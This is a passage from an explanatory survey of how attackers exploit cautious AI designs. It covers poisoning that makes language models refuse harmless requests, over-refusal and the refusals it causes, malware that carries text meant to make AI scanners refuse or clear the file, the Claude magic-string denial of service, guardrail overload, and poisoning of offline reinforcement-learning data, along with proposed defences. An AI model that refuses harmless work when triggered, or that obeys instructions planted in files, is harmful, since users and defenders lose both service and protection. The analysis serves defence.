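The researchers tried two defences. Both made the attack less effective, but they also made the safeguards much less accurate, so that they caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even when nobody was attacking. The researchers also recommend ordinary protection against phishing and software flaws, and a manual check whenever many requests fail.

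An attacker who can add to a model's training data can make it refuse harmless requests without altering the requests themselves. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%. With twenty examples that tied refusal to an innocent-looking phrase, the rates were 77.8% and 12.5% for requests containing the phrase.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that makes a model refuse requests about selected harmless topics or from selected groups of users. The attack could be hard to notice because most users would still get normal answers.

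*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues in the harmful training examples. They report that their training method, which takes these cues into account, balances resisting attempts to bypass safety training with answering harmless requests better than earlier methods. Their work addresses accidental over-refusal, so it doesn't show that the method would stop someone who searches for new triggers.

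### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have also tried to disable security tools by making them refuse. In June 2026, Ferreira reported in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that malicious code contained text meant to trigger AI scanners' safety rules. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes a passage explaining that, in a poorly designed system, such text can make a scanner refuse or reach a verdict before it gets to the malware.

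In September, *GuardBreaker*, an article by the security company ESET, described a similar attempt by a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine. The article documents the group's intention but doesn't report that a scanner was fooled.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. Some of the samples try to persuade the scanner that the file is harmless, so the 35% isn't a refusal rate.

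The harm depends on what the system does with a file that the scanner refuses to analyze. If the system treats the file as clean, the scanner's caution lets the malware in. If the system quarantines the file, the attempt to trigger a refusal draws attention to the malware. Fetterman notes that the text used to trigger the refusal has to be readable to work, so defenders can always look for it. He recommends that AI tools treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

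Attackers could also exploit a string that Anthropic had published for testing. The string made Claude refuse, so developers could use it to check how their applications handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get the string into a document, log or shared conversation could stop the model from answering. If the application saved the conversation and sent it back to the model each time, the refusals continued until someone removed the string. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

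Frichette's defences also apply to other triggers. An application can detect refusals and clear the affected history, filter untrusted text, and raise an alert when refusals suddenly increase. It can also hand the task to a person or a fixed rule.

Attackers can also overload a guardrail without making it refuse. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that planted content made guardrails use 13 to 63 times as many tokens in isolated tests and made delays up to 148 times as long in complete systems. At that maximum, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. One document could also slow other agents that shared the guardrail. If a check runs out of time, letting the action through removes the protection, but blocking it stops the system from working. *From Shield to Target* calls for guardrails with a fixed limit on computation, but the designer still has to decide what happens when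 a check reaches that limit.

### When true information reverses a preference

An outsider can exploit a maximin agent without lying to it. In another of Ellsberg's thought experiments, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can hold a ticket that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is black or yellow, or one that pays the same if it is red or yellow. Someone may then reveal that the ball is not yellow.

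| Ticket | Worst-case chance before | Worst-case chance after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the black-or-yellow ticket wins with 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, while the red-or-yellow ticket might win with only the 30 red ones. Afterward, the black-or-yellow ticket wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls. The red-or-yellow ticket now wins only if the ball is red, which has at least a one-third chance whatever the mixture, so the agent switches its preference to that ticket.

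Suppose the agent starts with the red-or-yellow ticket. A trader charges it $1 to swap for the black-or-yellow one. If the ball isn't yellow, the trader says so and charges another $1 to swap back. The agent ends up with its original ticket and $2 less. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and the agent has wasted $1. The agent loses money whatever the colour, and the trader doesn't need to know how many black balls the urn contains.

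An agent with a single set of probabilities avoids this loss. Both tickets pay if the ball is yellow, so the agent's choice depends only on whether red or black is more probable. Learning that the ball isn't yellow doesn't change which of the two is more probable.

The agent could instead commit to its first plan and keep the black-or-yellow ticket. Infra-Bayesian updating has this effect because its offset includes what each plan would have earned if the ball had been yellow. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that an agent that keeps to its plans must let irrelevant past costs affect its choices.

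In a version of their example, a winning bet pays $10, and the agent can pay $3 in advance to make yellow a winning colour. It accepts because a bet on black or yellow is then worth at least $3.67 after the fee, compared with $3.33 for a bet on red alone. If it then hears "not yellow", it keeps to the plan and bets on black. If the price were $4, it would decline the offer and, on hearing the same news, bet on red. The agent faces the same remaining choice in both cases but chooses differently because of money it has already spent or saved.

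An agent that foresees that information will change its mind, but can't commit to its original choice, has a reason to avoid that information. With the $100 tickets, it would pay up to about $33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow, so an outsider could charge it a fee for not telling it.

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prevent reversals by requiring the hypothesis set to be rectangular, like the sets that make planning easier in robust Markov decision processes. Here, that means the set must combine every plausible chance of yellow with every plausible chance of red if the ball isn't yellow. One combination, with no chance of yellow and a 100% chance of red otherwise, describes an urn of only red balls, although the agent knows that just 30 of the 90 are red. The worst case for a bet on black or yellow then falls to 0, so the agent prefers to bet on red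 or yellow from the start.

Epstein and Schneider accept that their method reverses the original preference in a similar example. They argue that consistency is more natural in economics and finance, where models often describe beliefs one step at a time. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when, so an outsider who controls the information the agent receives could release something the designer didn't plan for. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should specify what to do with whatever information arrives.

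Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) instead changes the updating rule so that, after the news, the agent drops the hypotheses that would overturn its plan. In the urn example, it could drop every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls, which raises the worst-case chance of black to one third and removes the reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that learning that the ball is not yellow gives the agent no reason to drop those mixtures, and that an agent with a different plan would have kept them. Hill (2020) argues that the standard definition of consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict.

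Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid unknown odds in experiments because they are used to opponents who can rig a bet. They consider this caution sensible against a real opponent but mistaken when the bet is on a draw from an urn that nobody controls. A machine that deals with strangers may face real opponents, but then it needs a model of what they want and what they can change, which a fixed worst-case rule doesn't provide.

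### Which designs each attack reaches

The table shows how these attacks apply to the main designs. Most entries are inferences from how the designs work, because nobody has tested the idealised agents against real opponents.

| Design | What an outsider can use | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Threats, timing of information | Pays, defers or reverses its plan |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | Threats | Pays, but keeps to its plan after news |
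| Pessimistic imitator | Unfamiliar situations | Asks its mentor more often |
| Bayesian guardrail | Planted evidence of harm | Blocks legitimate actions |
| Language model safeguards | Text in requests, files or training data | Refuse harmless work or stop scanning |
| Offline learner | Training records | Learns a bad policy |

Cohen and Hutter's agent can reverse its plan because it recalculates its minimum after every observation and keeps no offset. It defers to its mentor when every policy scores 0, which protects it from some threats, but an attacker could exploit this to use up the mentor's time. The pessimistic imitator doesn't compare payoffs, so a threat affects it only in the ways its models predict the threat would affect the mentor. In language model training, an optimiser can exploit errors in the reward model even without an outside attacker.

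Pessimistic value iteration avoids reversed preferences because it works backward and fixes an action for each state in advance. If the policy doesn't change after training, a later threat can't add to the agent's hypotheses, so an attacker has to reach the data before training ends.

### Poisoned records

Pessimism in offline learning protects an agent against missing records but not against false ones. In the earlier bandit example, the lower-bound rule preferred an arm with 1,000 pulls to one that had paid out on both of its pulls. Adding eight forged successes to the second arm's record would reverse that choice. The agent would then pick an arm that might be worthless, even though fewer than 1% of the records were false.

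In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) altered recorded data for the simulated walker, then trained four conservative algorithms on it. The table shows each algorithm's return in the true environment after the attack that damaged it most, and the effect of random changes under the same settings.

| Algorithm | Clean data | Random changes | Targeted changes | Loss from targeted changes |
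|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 681 | 82% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 522 | 83% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 411 | 85% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,197 | 33% |

IQL had the lowest return on clean data and the highest on poisoned data. Random changes did much less harm than targeted ones, so a test with random errors would greatly understate the danger. Qiu and colleagues also report that existing detection methods missed their changes. Even the weakest attack settings reduced CQL's return by 28%.

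An attacker may try to make a learner adopt a particular policy, not just perform poorly. *COPA* (2022) describes earlier work in which the attacker does this by changing recorded rewards. A learner that successfully follows the altered data would then do what the attacker wants.

Certified defences limit the damage by guaranteeing a result for any attack up to a given size. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guaranteed performance would fall by at most 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned. The earlier method used for comparison could tolerate only 0.008%. In a dataset of a million records, those limits are 70,000 and 80 poisoned records. But a guarantee that allows performance to halve would be too weak for a hospital or a power plant.
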